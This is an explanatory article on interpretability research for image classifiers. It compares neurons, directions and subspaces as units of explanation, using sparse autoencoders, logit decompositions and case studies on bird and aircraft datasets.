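# Subspaces of neural network activations as units of explanation, with cases from fine-grained classification

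## Neurons, directions and subspaces of activation space

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or types of aircraft. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another using coefficients learned in training. The first list holds the pixels, and the last holds one score per class. The lists in between have no labels. Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, tries to work out what these intermediate numbers represent. Researchers disagree about how to divide the lists into meaningful parts. Some examine one number at a time, and others look for weighted combinations of numbers. A more recent proposal is to take several combinations together, as a subspace, and explain the subspace as a whole. Researchers have tried this on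 classifiers of birds, butterflies, scenes and medical images. Many of these tasks are fine-grained, meaning that the classes look alike and must be told apart by small visual differences.

### The geometry of a layer

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image and produce an activation vector at each position in a coarse grid, with one entry (a channel) per filter. Many classifiers average these vectors over all positions and compute the class scores from the average. A layer's activation space is the space of all activation vectors it could produce. It has one axis per neuron or channel, so a layer with 512 channels has a 512-dimensional activation space.

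A direction is a line through the origin of this space. The direction (0.6, 0.8), for instance, corresponds to 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. A neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. A subspace consists of every vector that one can build by scaling and adding a given set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the set. The projection of an activation vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in that subspace. If the subspace consists of the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the projection of (3, 4, 2) is (3, 4, 0), and (0, 0, 2) is left over.

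That example uses a group of neurons, so projecting only requires keeping some entries and setting the others to zero. Most subspaces do not line up with the axes. The plane built from (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) involves all three neurons and contains none of the three axes, so no choice of neurons to keep or delete isolates it. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) order the options from least to most freedom: single neurons, directions at right angles to one another, arbitrary directions, and arbitrary subspaces, which include all the others as special cases. Perpendicular subspaces can still be treated much like groups of neurons. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) rotate the whole activation space and then group the new coordinates. The difficulty is in finding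 the right rotation and group sizes.

A subspace is flat and extends without limit, but the activation vectors that a network produces may occupy only a curved region inside it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. The circle lies in a plane. Projecting the points onto any single direction in that plane makes days from the two halves of the circle overlap, so only the full plane preserves the order. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, calls such a curved region a representation manifold and distinguishes it from the smallest subspace that contains it. That subspace can have many more dimensions than the quantity it represents. For example, a running count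 of characters is a single number, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) places a language model's curve for it in a six-dimensional subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a comparable loop for the orientation of curves in an image classifier. Finding the subspace is therefore a separate task from finding the shape inside it.

### What a unit of explanation is for

An explanation of a classifier has to name parts and give each a role. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes these roles in causal terms. The input is a cause, the output is an effect, and the unit of explanation is a mediator, an intermediate quantity through which the input affects the output. Researchers measure a mediator's importance by changing its value, leaving the rest of the network alone and recording how the output changes. A person should be able to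 say what a good unit represents, and the network's output should depend on it.

The demands conflict with each other and with the need for units that are practical to search for. A whole layer certainly affects the output, but it holds so much that naming it explains little. Single neurons are easy to test one by one, but a layer with 512 channels has 2^512 possible groups of neurons, about 10^154, which is too many to try. Directions and general subspaces vary continuously, so researchers can't list them all and must instead find them by fitting extra coefficients that are not part of the original network. Mueller and colleagues point out that this fitting can introduce errors of its own. They also consider subspaces harder to locate than single directions, since the search generally requires a specific hypothesis about the network, labelled data that isolate the target, or enough computing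 power to cluster smaller units. The extra work is justified only if a subspace explains something that neurons and directions miss.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

There was strong evidence for treating individual neurons as units of explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The network had been given no object labels, but neuron 150 in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes. A threshold on that neuron's activation separated airplane pictures from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy (chance was 50%). They then removed neurons by setting their output to zero. For the class "ski resort", removing the 20 most important of the 512 neurons lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to chance. When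 they kept only those 20, accuracy was still 77.7%.

This is good evidence that a class can depend on a small part of a layer, but weaker evidence that the right part is a single neuron, because twenty neurons together span a 20-dimensional subspace aligned with the axes. Bau and colleagues also labelled each neuron with the concept (a visual property a person could name) that matched it best, which does not show what else the neuron responds to. Neuron 150's match with airplanes was far from exact, since the overlap between its most active regions and the outlines of airplanes was 9.0% of their combined area.

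Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns, so they have no single best description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron in a language model that fires for city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. It attributes the problem to the fact that the network's architecture fixes the axes of activation space while training determines which directions carry meaning, so the two need not align.

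In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason for the mismatch. A network may benefit from representing more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles, and a network can assign a feature to each. They call this arrangement superposition. The overlapping directions interfere, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too.

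Their smallest demonstration has five features but only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent from most inputs, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two far corners. The network's last step sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset can suppress the 0.31. Sparsity matters because this arrangement works only if features that are not neighbours are rarely active together. When two of them are active at strength 1, the absent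 feature between them gets a signal of 0.62, while the two that are present get only 0.19 each.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what carries over from such small networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct. If a set of perpendicular features is rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron takes part in several features even though the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting values can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features. A polysemantic neuron in a bird classifier therefore shows that the neuron's axis is a poor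 unit of explanation, but not which unit would be better or whether the layer has too few dimensions for its features.

Superposition alone is a reason to look for directions, and the most widely used remedy, the sparse autoencoder, is trained to find a large set of them. Two further arguments support looking for subspaces. First, some properties, such as the circle of weekdays, have more than one dimension and lose their structure when forced onto a line. Second, Huang and Hahn argue that superposition causes little interference because of mutual exclusion, more than sparsity in general. Features that never occur together cannot interfere with one another, so a network can pack them tightly into one subspace, while features that do occur together need separate, perpendicular subspaces. In their toy model, two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features shared 12 dimensions. After training,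 the directions within each group overlapped, and each group occupied a five-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the other's.

Applying this to birds is a conjecture, because the experiments behind it used toy data and language models. A crown is usually one colour at a time, while crown colours and bill shapes occur in many combinations, so one might expect a subspace for each attribute. The theory is also unsettled, because Engels and colleagues use a different criterion. They count a multidimensional feature as a genuine unit only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Their example of a feature that does split is "breed of dog", encoded with a separate direction for each breed. By their criterion, a set of mutually exclusive breeds is a collection of smaller features, whereas on Huang and Hahn's account it is a natural candidate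 for a single subspace.

### Contributions to a class score

Whatever the units are, an explanation of a decision must say how much each of them added to it. In the layer just before the class scores this is a matter of simple algebra. Let **a** be the activation vector that enters the final layer, **w** the list of weights for one class and *b* a constant for that class, the bias. The class's raw score, or logit, is

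logit = **w**·**a** + *b*,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Now divide activation space into subspaces S1, S2 and so on, all at right angles to one another and together filling the space, and write P_k for the projection onto subspace number *k*. Both vectors are then the sum of their projections: **a** is the sum of all P_k **a**, and **w** is the sum of all P_k **w**. Multiplying the two sums gives a product for every pair of subspaces. Vectors from perpendicular subspaces have a dot product of zero, so every product that mixes two different subspaces vanishes, and what remains is

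**w**·**a** = Σ_k (P_k **w**)·(P_k **a**).

Each term is the contribution of one subspace, and together with the bias the terms add up exactly to the logit. If an analysis has identified only some of the subspaces, the part of the activation vector outside them, the residual, contributes one more term. Vielhaben and colleagues use a version of this equation that also handles subspaces that are not perpendicular. They also apply it before averaging over image positions, so that each position has its own contribution from each subspace. This gives one heatmap per subspace, and the average of each heatmap is that subspace's contribution to the logit. The sum is exact only because the final layer is linear. For earlier layers, which are followed by non-linear steps, calculating contributions requires a separate attribution method.

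Vielhaben and colleagues call this property completeness and regard it as a guarantee that their concepts relate to the model's actual reasoning. The guarantee is weak. The equation holds for every division of the space into perpendicular subspaces, including a random one, so completeness does not show that a division is a good one. The size of the residual is more informative. If a few subspaces account for nearly all of the logit and the residual for little, the subspaces at least cover most of the decision.

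A fine-grained decision depends less on any single logit than on the gap between two. For classes A and B with weights **w_A** and **w_B**, the same steps give

logit A − logit B = Σ_k (P_k (**w_A** − **w_B**))·(P_k **a**) + (b_A − b_B).

The gap between the two classes' logits matters because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the gap.

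### A worked example

In this example, a layer has three neurons and an image has the activation vector (3, 4, 2). Class A has weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), class B has weights (1.2, 0.2, 0.5), and both biases are zero. S1 is the plane spanned by the first two axes, and S2 is the third axis.

| | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of S1 | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of S2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
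| Logit | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The classifier chooses A over B with odds of about 1.8 to 1. S1 accounts for the whole logit gap of 0.6. S2 raises both logits by 1, so it does not affect the choice between them. An explanation of A's logit alone would correctly credit S2 with a sixth of the score, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the classifier chose A over B.

Within S1, each axis's contribution depends on the choice of axes. The weight difference is (−0.2, 0.3, 0), so the first neuron contributes −0.2 × 3 = −0.6 and the second contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. These contributions have opposite signs, and the second is larger. If we rotate the axes within the plane to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the image has coordinates 5 and 0, and the weight difference has coordinates 0.12 and 0.34. The contributions are then 0.6 and 0. Both calculations are correct. The opposition between the two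 neurons depends on the axes, but the total of 0.6 does not, because the projection onto S1 is the same whichever pair of perpendicular axes describes the plane.

The second rotated axis contributed zero for the first image because the first rotated axis points along the projection of that image's activation vector. For another image, with activations (4, 3, 2), the same axes contribute about 0.58 and −0.48, so the subspace's total is 0.1. A researcher who dropped the second axis because it contributed nothing for the first image would put the subspace's total for this one at about 0.58 instead of 0.1.

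A subspace's total contribution to the gap does not depend on the axes chosen inside it, but it does depend on how the analyst divides the space into subspaces. If S1 had been the first axis alone and S2 the other two, their contributions would have been −0.6 and 1.2.

Explaining a decision between just two classes may not require a plane. For a single pair, a linear final layer uses only one direction, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and moving the activation vector at right angles to it does not change the gap between their scores. But a classifier of 200 species has 19,900 pairs, whose weight differences can span up to 199 dimensions. Giving each pair its own direction would make the explanation very long, and a subspace that serves many pairs could shorten it considerably. Whether trained networks contain such subspaces is an empirical question, and examining a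 single decision cannot settle it.

### Why classes that look alike are hard to explain

Two similar species tend to have similar weights, because most evidence for one is also evidence for the other. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which both have blue bodies and differ visibly mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM, a standard method that highlights the image regions which raise a class's logit, produced nearly identical heatmaps for the two species on the same photograph, mostly highlighting the body. Both heatmaps were correct, but each explained only one logit and not the difference between the two.

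Zhang and colleagues instead explain the logit of the true class minus a fraction γ of the logit of a similar class. In the final layer, this means replacing the weights **w_A** with **w_A** − γ**w_B**. The default, γ = 0.6, reduces shared evidence without eliminating it. In the worked example, S2 would keep a contribution of 0.4, whereas subtracting the full logit would leave it with zero. To test the heatmaps, they masked the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far confidence in the true class fell beyond any fall for its closest rival. Adding the comparison to Grad-CAM raised this figure from 0.101 to 0.112 on a standard set of bird photographs and from 0.174 to 0.192 on a larger bird collection. The gains are modest, but they recur with two other heatmap methods. The heatmap still shows only where the difference lies in the image. It doesn't show what the network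 represents there, which could be a colour, a texture or an outline. Neurons, directions and subspaces are rival answers to that question.

Variation within each class makes that question harder. The standard bird dataset, CUB-200-2011, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues note in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that some pairs of species are almost indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers, while pictures of a single species differ greatly in lighting, background and pose, with birds flying, swimming or half hidden by branches. Much of the variation in the activation vectors will therefore be unrelated to species, and a method that looks for the largest variation may well find pose first. Training examples are also scarce. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, or about 30 training images per species, as *Re-rank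 Coarse Classification with Local Region Enhanced Features for Fine-Grained Image Recognition* (2021) also reports.

CUB-200-2011 is attractive for work on explanations because of its annotations. Workers recruited online marked the location of 15 body parts in each image and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them a colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. Researchers can use these labels to check a claim that a subspace matches belly colour, for example. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with those of ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

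*Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (Maji, Rahtu and colleagues, 2013) introduced FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of 10,000 photographs, mostly taken by aircraft spotters, sorted into 100 variants, 70 families and 30 manufacturers. The Boeing 737-300, for example, is a variant in the Boeing 737 family. Aircraft are rigid, which removes most of the difficulty with pose, but airlines paint the same model in different liveries, so the most conspicuous colours in a picture may not help identify the type. Variants within a family can differ in little except length, which is hard to judge from one photograph. Maji and colleagues suggest that counting the windows may be the best way to tell them apart. Their baseline, which predates the wide use of deep networks, recognised 94.1% of Eurofighter Typhoons but only 6.1% of Boeing 737-300s.

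The choice of label level changes which distinctions need explaining. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the 70 families, which removes the cases that require counting windows but leaves some classes that differ only in subtle structural details. FGVC-Aircraft also has less annotation than the bird set. It provides a box around each aircraft and the three levels of names, but no labels for engines, tails or wings, so evidence that a subspace corresponds to one of these parts has to come from elsewhere.

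## Single units in aircraft and species classifiers

One way to find out what a neuron represents is to compare its activations with labelled images. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, scores how well each neuron matches labelled objects, parts, textures and materials, and Bau and colleagues used it to label the neurons of their scene classifier. The method can only return labels that someone has already attached to the images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* notes that this is a limitation when the useful cues are local, specific to one dataset or hard to list in advance. Aircraft recognition is such a case, since the label "airplane" explains nothing in a classifier whose images all show aircraft. The alternative is to find units first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and name them afterwards.

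### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector **a** into a much longer list **z**:

**z** = ReLU(W_enc **a** + **b**_enc).

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, **b**_enc is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then computes an approximation **â** of the original vector:

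**â** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of **z** gives the distance to move along it. The rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. An SAE feature is one entry of **z** together with its direction. Despite the name, training does not guarantee that a feature matches a concept.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

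loss = MSE(**â**, **a**) + λ · mean(|**z**|).

The first term is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so training favours descriptions with few active features, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for this sparsity. Without the second term, an SAE with more features than the layer has channels could copy its input perfectly without revealing anything about it.

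### Eight features of an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. After fine-tuning on FGVC-Aircraft images cropped to the aircraft, the network reached 92.2% accuracy on 70 families. The SAE took its inputs from the end of the last convolutional stage, where each image yields 49 activation vectors, one for each position in a 7 × 7 grid, with 768 channels each. The SAE had 8,192 features, more than ten times the number of channels, and λ was 0.01.

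On test images the reconstructions had an explained variance of 0.9978, so they missed only about 0.2% of the variation in the activation vectors. It is harder to judge whether the SAE found a sparse description, because the paper doesn't report how many features are active at a typical position, and an SAE can generally reconstruct activations more accurately by using more active features.

To interpret the features, the study collected the 50 test patches that activated each one most, ranked the features by their average activation on those patches, and inspected the top 100. It then picked eight by hand for further tests, favouring features that were easy to interpret and different from one another, so these eight may not be typical of the other 8,184.

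| Feature | Patterns in its 50 most active patches | Most common family |
|---|---|---|
| 1420 | Flap track fairings (pods under the wing that cover the flap mechanism); also various parts of the fuselage | A330 (36%) |
| 1589 | Cockpits of old warplanes; sometimes noses | DHC-1 (78%) |
| 2545 | Rear landing gear; also engines | Boeing 737 (100%) |
| 2817 | Rear landing gear struts; also fuselage and areas near engines | Dash 8 (100%) |
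| 3807 | Windows of business jets | Gulfstream (90%) |
| 3822 | Struts between the wings of biplanes | DH-82 (98%) |
| 3892 | Areas near wings and engines | Boeing 747 (100%) |
| 6392 | Windows of airliners | Boeing 737 (78%) |

Some features make finer distinctions than a general list of aircraft parts would, such as between the windows of business jets and those of airliners, which activate different features. But none of the eight responds to only one part, and the study treats its labels as approximate. Three of the features each have top patches from only one aircraft family, so the patches cannot show whether feature 2545, for example, represents landing gear in general or the appearance of a Boeing 737 near its landing gear.

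### Blurring the picture and suppressing the feature

The study tested the eight features in two ways, using each feature's 50 top patches. The first test blurred the patch where the feature was most active, or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and compared the result with blurring a random patch or block in the same image. The second left the image unchanged and set the feature's entry in **z** to zero, either at the most active position or at all 49, before decoding **z** and passing the result to the rest of the classifier. The control for this test was a random feature. The drops in the second test are relative to the SAE's ordinary reconstruction, so they exclude any damage from encoding and decoding.

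The table gives averages over the eight features. The margin is the logit of the true family minus the highest logit among the other families, and confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to the family it originally predicted.

| Intervention | Logit drop | Margin drop | Confidence drop | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur selected patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 0.018 | 1.5% |
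| Blur random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Blur block around selected patch | 4.503 | 4.909 | 0.322 | 22.0% |
| Blur random block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 0.059 | 4.5% |
| Suppress feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | 0% |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | under 0.001 | 0% |
| Suppress random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0% |

A margin drop of 4.909 divides the odds of the true family against its strongest rival by about 135, while a drop of 0.113 lowers them by about 11%. Suppressing feature 3892, the Boeing 747 feature, had the largest effect of any suppression. It lowered the margin by 0.352 and the odds by about 30%, but changed no predictions. The count of changed predictions is a coarse measure because it depends on how far ahead the true family was at the start. Blurring the block around feature 2545 lowered the margin by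 5.693, more than the average, yet changed only 4% of predictions.

The blurring test shows that the selected regions matter to the classifier, but it shows much less about the features, because a blur alters every channel at those positions, not just the direction under study. For feature 1420, blurring the block produced the largest logit drop of the eight (5.846) and changed 54% of predictions, but suppressing the feature everywhere had the smallest effect (0.012). The biplane feature, 3822, had the smallest drop from blurring (2.691) and the third largest from suppression (0.121). The random blocks are also a lenient control, because some will contain mostly sky or runway. A stricter comparison would blur another equally detailed part of the aircraft.

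Suppression tests the feature itself, but its control is weak too. If the SAE's code is sparse, a random feature is usually inactive already, and setting it to zero changes nothing. The size of the effect for the selected features is the informative result. These activations pass through only an average over the 49 positions, a rescaling step and a linear layer before reaching the logits, so the logit drop from suppressing a feature everywhere is close to that feature's contribution, as defined earlier for a linear final layer. Suppression at one position has so little effect because the averaging divides any local change by 49.

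A contribution of about 0.1 is small, since it would take roughly 43 features with the average effect to match the margin loss from blurring one block. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the evidence for a family is spread over many features and positions, and that single features are not decisive. It suggests suppressing related features together, because removing them one at a time may underestimate the effect of a concept they share.

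### What the most active images leave open

The labels in the aircraft study depend on someone looking at the patches that activate a feature most. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, argue that such patches are ambiguous, especially for classes that look alike. Visual properties often occur together. For example, the colour and texture of a bird's plumage are always in the same place. Gu and colleagues show two SAE features that have nearly identical top images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.

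Their remedy is to change the feature and look at the result. They trained SAEs on two large image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which divide an image into 256 patches and produce an activation vector of 1,024 numbers for each. These SAEs have 16,384 features and use a quota of about 32 active features per patch in place of the penalty λ. To edit feature *k*, Gu and colleagues change the activation vector **a** of a patch to

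**a**′ = **a** + (γ − 1) z_k **d**_k,

where z_k is the feature's activation and **d**_k its direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and 2 doubles the feature. Because the formula adds only the change to the original vector, the SAE's reconstruction errors stay out of the edit. The edit covers the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four. A separate network then turns the edited vectors back into a picture.

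In one bird example, the images with high and low activation suggested that the feature represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented tail pose or flight. Amplifying the feature made the tail whiter without changing its pose, which allowed a more specific interpretation than the original photographs did.

To measure the benefit, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images activated it more. The images in each pair were similar overall but differed strongly in that feature. The test used 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and encoder, and guessing would be right half the time. NABirds is a second bird collection, and Cars contains car models. These are the accuracies for DINOv3, in per cent:

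| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Most active images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Most active images and edits | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Most and least active images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The most active images identify a feature less reliably in the bird and car collections than in ImageNet, which supports the complaint about classes that look alike. Adding the edits to both kinds of photograph raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3. Showing images in which the feature is inactive raised accuracy considerably more and requires no edits. The judge was a language model, so the result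 may differ for human readers. The experiment also used general-purpose encoders without a species classifier, so it measures how well someone can describe a feature but does not test whether any classification depends on it.

When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, against 50% by chance. They also edited features of DINOv3's summary vector for the whole image by combining the directions of many patch features, weighted by their influence on the target. These edits moved the target in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases. With more than 32 patch features, they were also more selective than moving the patches along the gradient, the direction that raises the target fastest. The two success rates come from different targets and different kinds of edit, so the difference between them does not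 isolate the effect of combining directions.

### Grouping neurons

Other researchers keep the network's own neurons and combine them. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, which automatically labels neurons with words. FALCON crops the images that activate a neuron most and finds matching captions with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It then discards any word that also fits similar images in which the neuron is inactive. For a neuron that responds to komondors, a dog breed with a corded coat, FALCON keeps "shaggy" and "corded" but discards "dog" and "white".

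FALCON found little to describe in most neurons. Across seven versions of ResNet-50, the share of neurons that passed a strict activation threshold on more than ten images ranged from 0.68% to 25.63%, and many of those neurons still had no visible theme. Pairs of neurons were sometimes easier to interpret. In one encoder, neuron 763 responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and corals, and neuron 1927 to both rockets and morel mushrooms, but images that strongly activated both neurons showed only morels. When neuron 763 was active together with neuron 1007, the images showed coral reefs.

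To find such groups, FALCON lists the neurons that activate above the threshold for each image and collects the images that share a list. It keeps a group of neurons if more than ten images share it and CLIP rates those images as similar on average. The search stays manageable because it considers only combinations that occur in the images. FALCON found between 91 and 293 interpretable groups per network, though many of the groups in its search contained only one or two neurons.

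There is little evidence that groups of neurons are better units than single neurons. Requiring two neurons to be active at once leaves fewer images, and those tend to look more alike whether or not the network uses the pair together. FALCON then keeps only the groups whose images are similar according to CLIP. Its human study tested the quality of the words, not whether groups are better units. Over 115 neurons, participants preferred FALCON's words in 86.40% of cases and Network Dissection's in 0.12%. A FALCON group is also narrower than the word "subspaces" in the paper's title suggests. Two neurons span a plane, but the group describes only the region where both are strongly active.

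*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups neurons by their role in recognising a particular class. It takes the class's logit as its first target and looks for the neurons in the layer below whose removal would most change which image patches activate that target. An exhaustive search is impossible, so it estimates each neuron's influence with integrated gradients, which add up the target's sensitivity to a neuron as that neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. It keeps the top 16 neurons and repeats the process with each of them as a target, layer by layer. It also sorts the 50 image patches that most activate each selected neuron into clusters, so a polysemantic neuron gets several. Neurons with similar clusters form a group, and a neuron can belong to more than one group.

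In ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet on ImageNet, masking the selected neurons reduced accuracy much more than masking the same number of random ones. In one layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while random masking had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons also preserved accuracy better than keeping random ones, although sets of four or eight gave unstable results. These results confirm that the procedure finds important neurons, as the removal experiments of Bau and colleagues did for scenes, but they don't test the groups. A method that ranks neurons individually by their effect on the output chose largely the same ones, with an overlap score of 0.72 for ResNet-50 and 0.79 for GoogLeNet, where 1 would mean identical sets.

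The better evidence for groups comes from a case study of images that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees. Cao and colleagues found one group of neurons for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for bees. When they masked the petal group or the background group, the network no longer predicted "bee", while masking random neurons made almost no difference. The bee logit fell most on images that showed the matching petals or greenery. Cao and colleagues ran similar checks on two other classes.

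Like the aircraft study, NeurFlow has the weakness of defining what a neuron represents only by its most active patches. Cao and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks. A neuron's influence score predicts the effect of removing that neuron fairly well, but when several are removed, the correlation between the sum of their scores and the effect weakens as the number of neurons grows to 50. This may be because the neurons interact, or because there is less left to disrupt once the first few are gone.

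### Splitting neurons

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and divide a polysemantic neuron into subunits. They assume that when unrelated patterns activate the same neuron, they do so through different neurons in the previous layer. Each time the neuron activates strongly, they multiply each activation in the previous layer by its weight into the neuron to measure how much that input contributed. They then cluster these lists of contributions with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters, and create one subunit per cluster. They assign each incoming weight to the subunit whose cluster clearly relies on it most, or share it among several subunits that rely on it about equally.

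Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on three inputs. Dogs activate it mainly through the first input and violins mainly through the second, and both use the third. DUNE would create a dog subunit with weights 0.9, 0 and 0.25 and a violin subunit with weights 0, 0.8 and 0.25. The subunits' weights add up to those of the original neuron, and so do their outputs. The subunits' weights give two directions in the previous layer's activation space, which span a small subspace containing the original neuron's direction.

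Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several SAEs on DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3, using ImageNet. DUNE scored 64.85 for similarity among the images that most activate a unit, compared with 36.2 for the original neurons and 56.92 for the best SAE. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3% with DUNE. Replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions lowered it to between 77.6% and 82.9%, except for one SAE that kept nearly all the accuracy but scored only 22.59 for similarity. Language models ranked DUNE second, behind a simpler factorisation method that lost six points of accuracy. DUNE's units were also more consistent across repeated runs than those of the SAEs.

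The unchanged accuracy is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the subunits are meaningful, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, would preserve the output. The case for DUNE depends on the similarity scores, which Bağcı and colleagues describe as proxies. DUNE also handles each neuron separately, so several neurons may produce subunits for the same concept. Its subunits are rarely inactive and can have negative activations, which makes them harder to interpret than SAE features. It currently works for linear layers and the simplest type of convolution. The main experiments use ImageNet and everyday scenes, where the unrelated patterns that activate a neuron are as different as dogs and violins. Two similar wing patterns may reach a neuron through much the same inputs, which would make them harder for DUNE to separate.

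### The case for single directions

Single directions have practical advantages that these alternatives partly lack. Training one SAE yields thousands of candidate directions without labels, and students can do this work, as the aircraft study grew out of a bachelor's project. A direction is easy to interpret as a scale, with more of something at one end and less at the other. Gu and colleagues' edit has only one setting, γ, so two pictures are enough to show its effect. Editing within a two-dimensional subspace also requires choosing which way to move, and a pair of pictures shows only one of the possible choices. One direction is enough to explain a linear final layer's choice between two classes.

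The small effects in the aircraft study are compatible with single directions being units of explanation, since a network might recognise a Boeing 747 from dozens of independent cues, each with its own direction and each contributing little. The results would look much the same if the network represented one property in several dimensions and the SAE had divided it among several features. Suppressing related features together, as the study proposes, would measure the group's contribution but could not distinguish these two cases, because the network is nearly linear after this layer and the joint effect would be close to the sum of the separate effects in both. Distinguishing the cases requires examining how the activation vectors are arranged in the subspace that the features span.

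## Curve detectors and multidimensional visual features

Curves are convenient for testing whether a visual property needs several dimensions, because a program can draw the same curve at any angle. If a network represents orientation as a loop in activation space, rotating the curve through 360 degrees should move the activation vector around that loop. Researchers can then compare how neurons, SAE features and larger subspaces divide up the loop. They usually study InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that classifies ImageNet photographs.

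### Neurons and SAE features as a curve turns

Several neurons in InceptionV1's early layers detect curves. Each responds most to one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, so the most active neuron changes as the curve rotates. Their preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, and at some orientations no neuron responds strongly. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested their features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the neurons, and others responded at orientations where no neuron responded strongly.

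The SAE also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the neuron's three main features, two responded to one orientation each and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. In those, the feature that responded to both orientations was weaker and the other two were stronger. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey.

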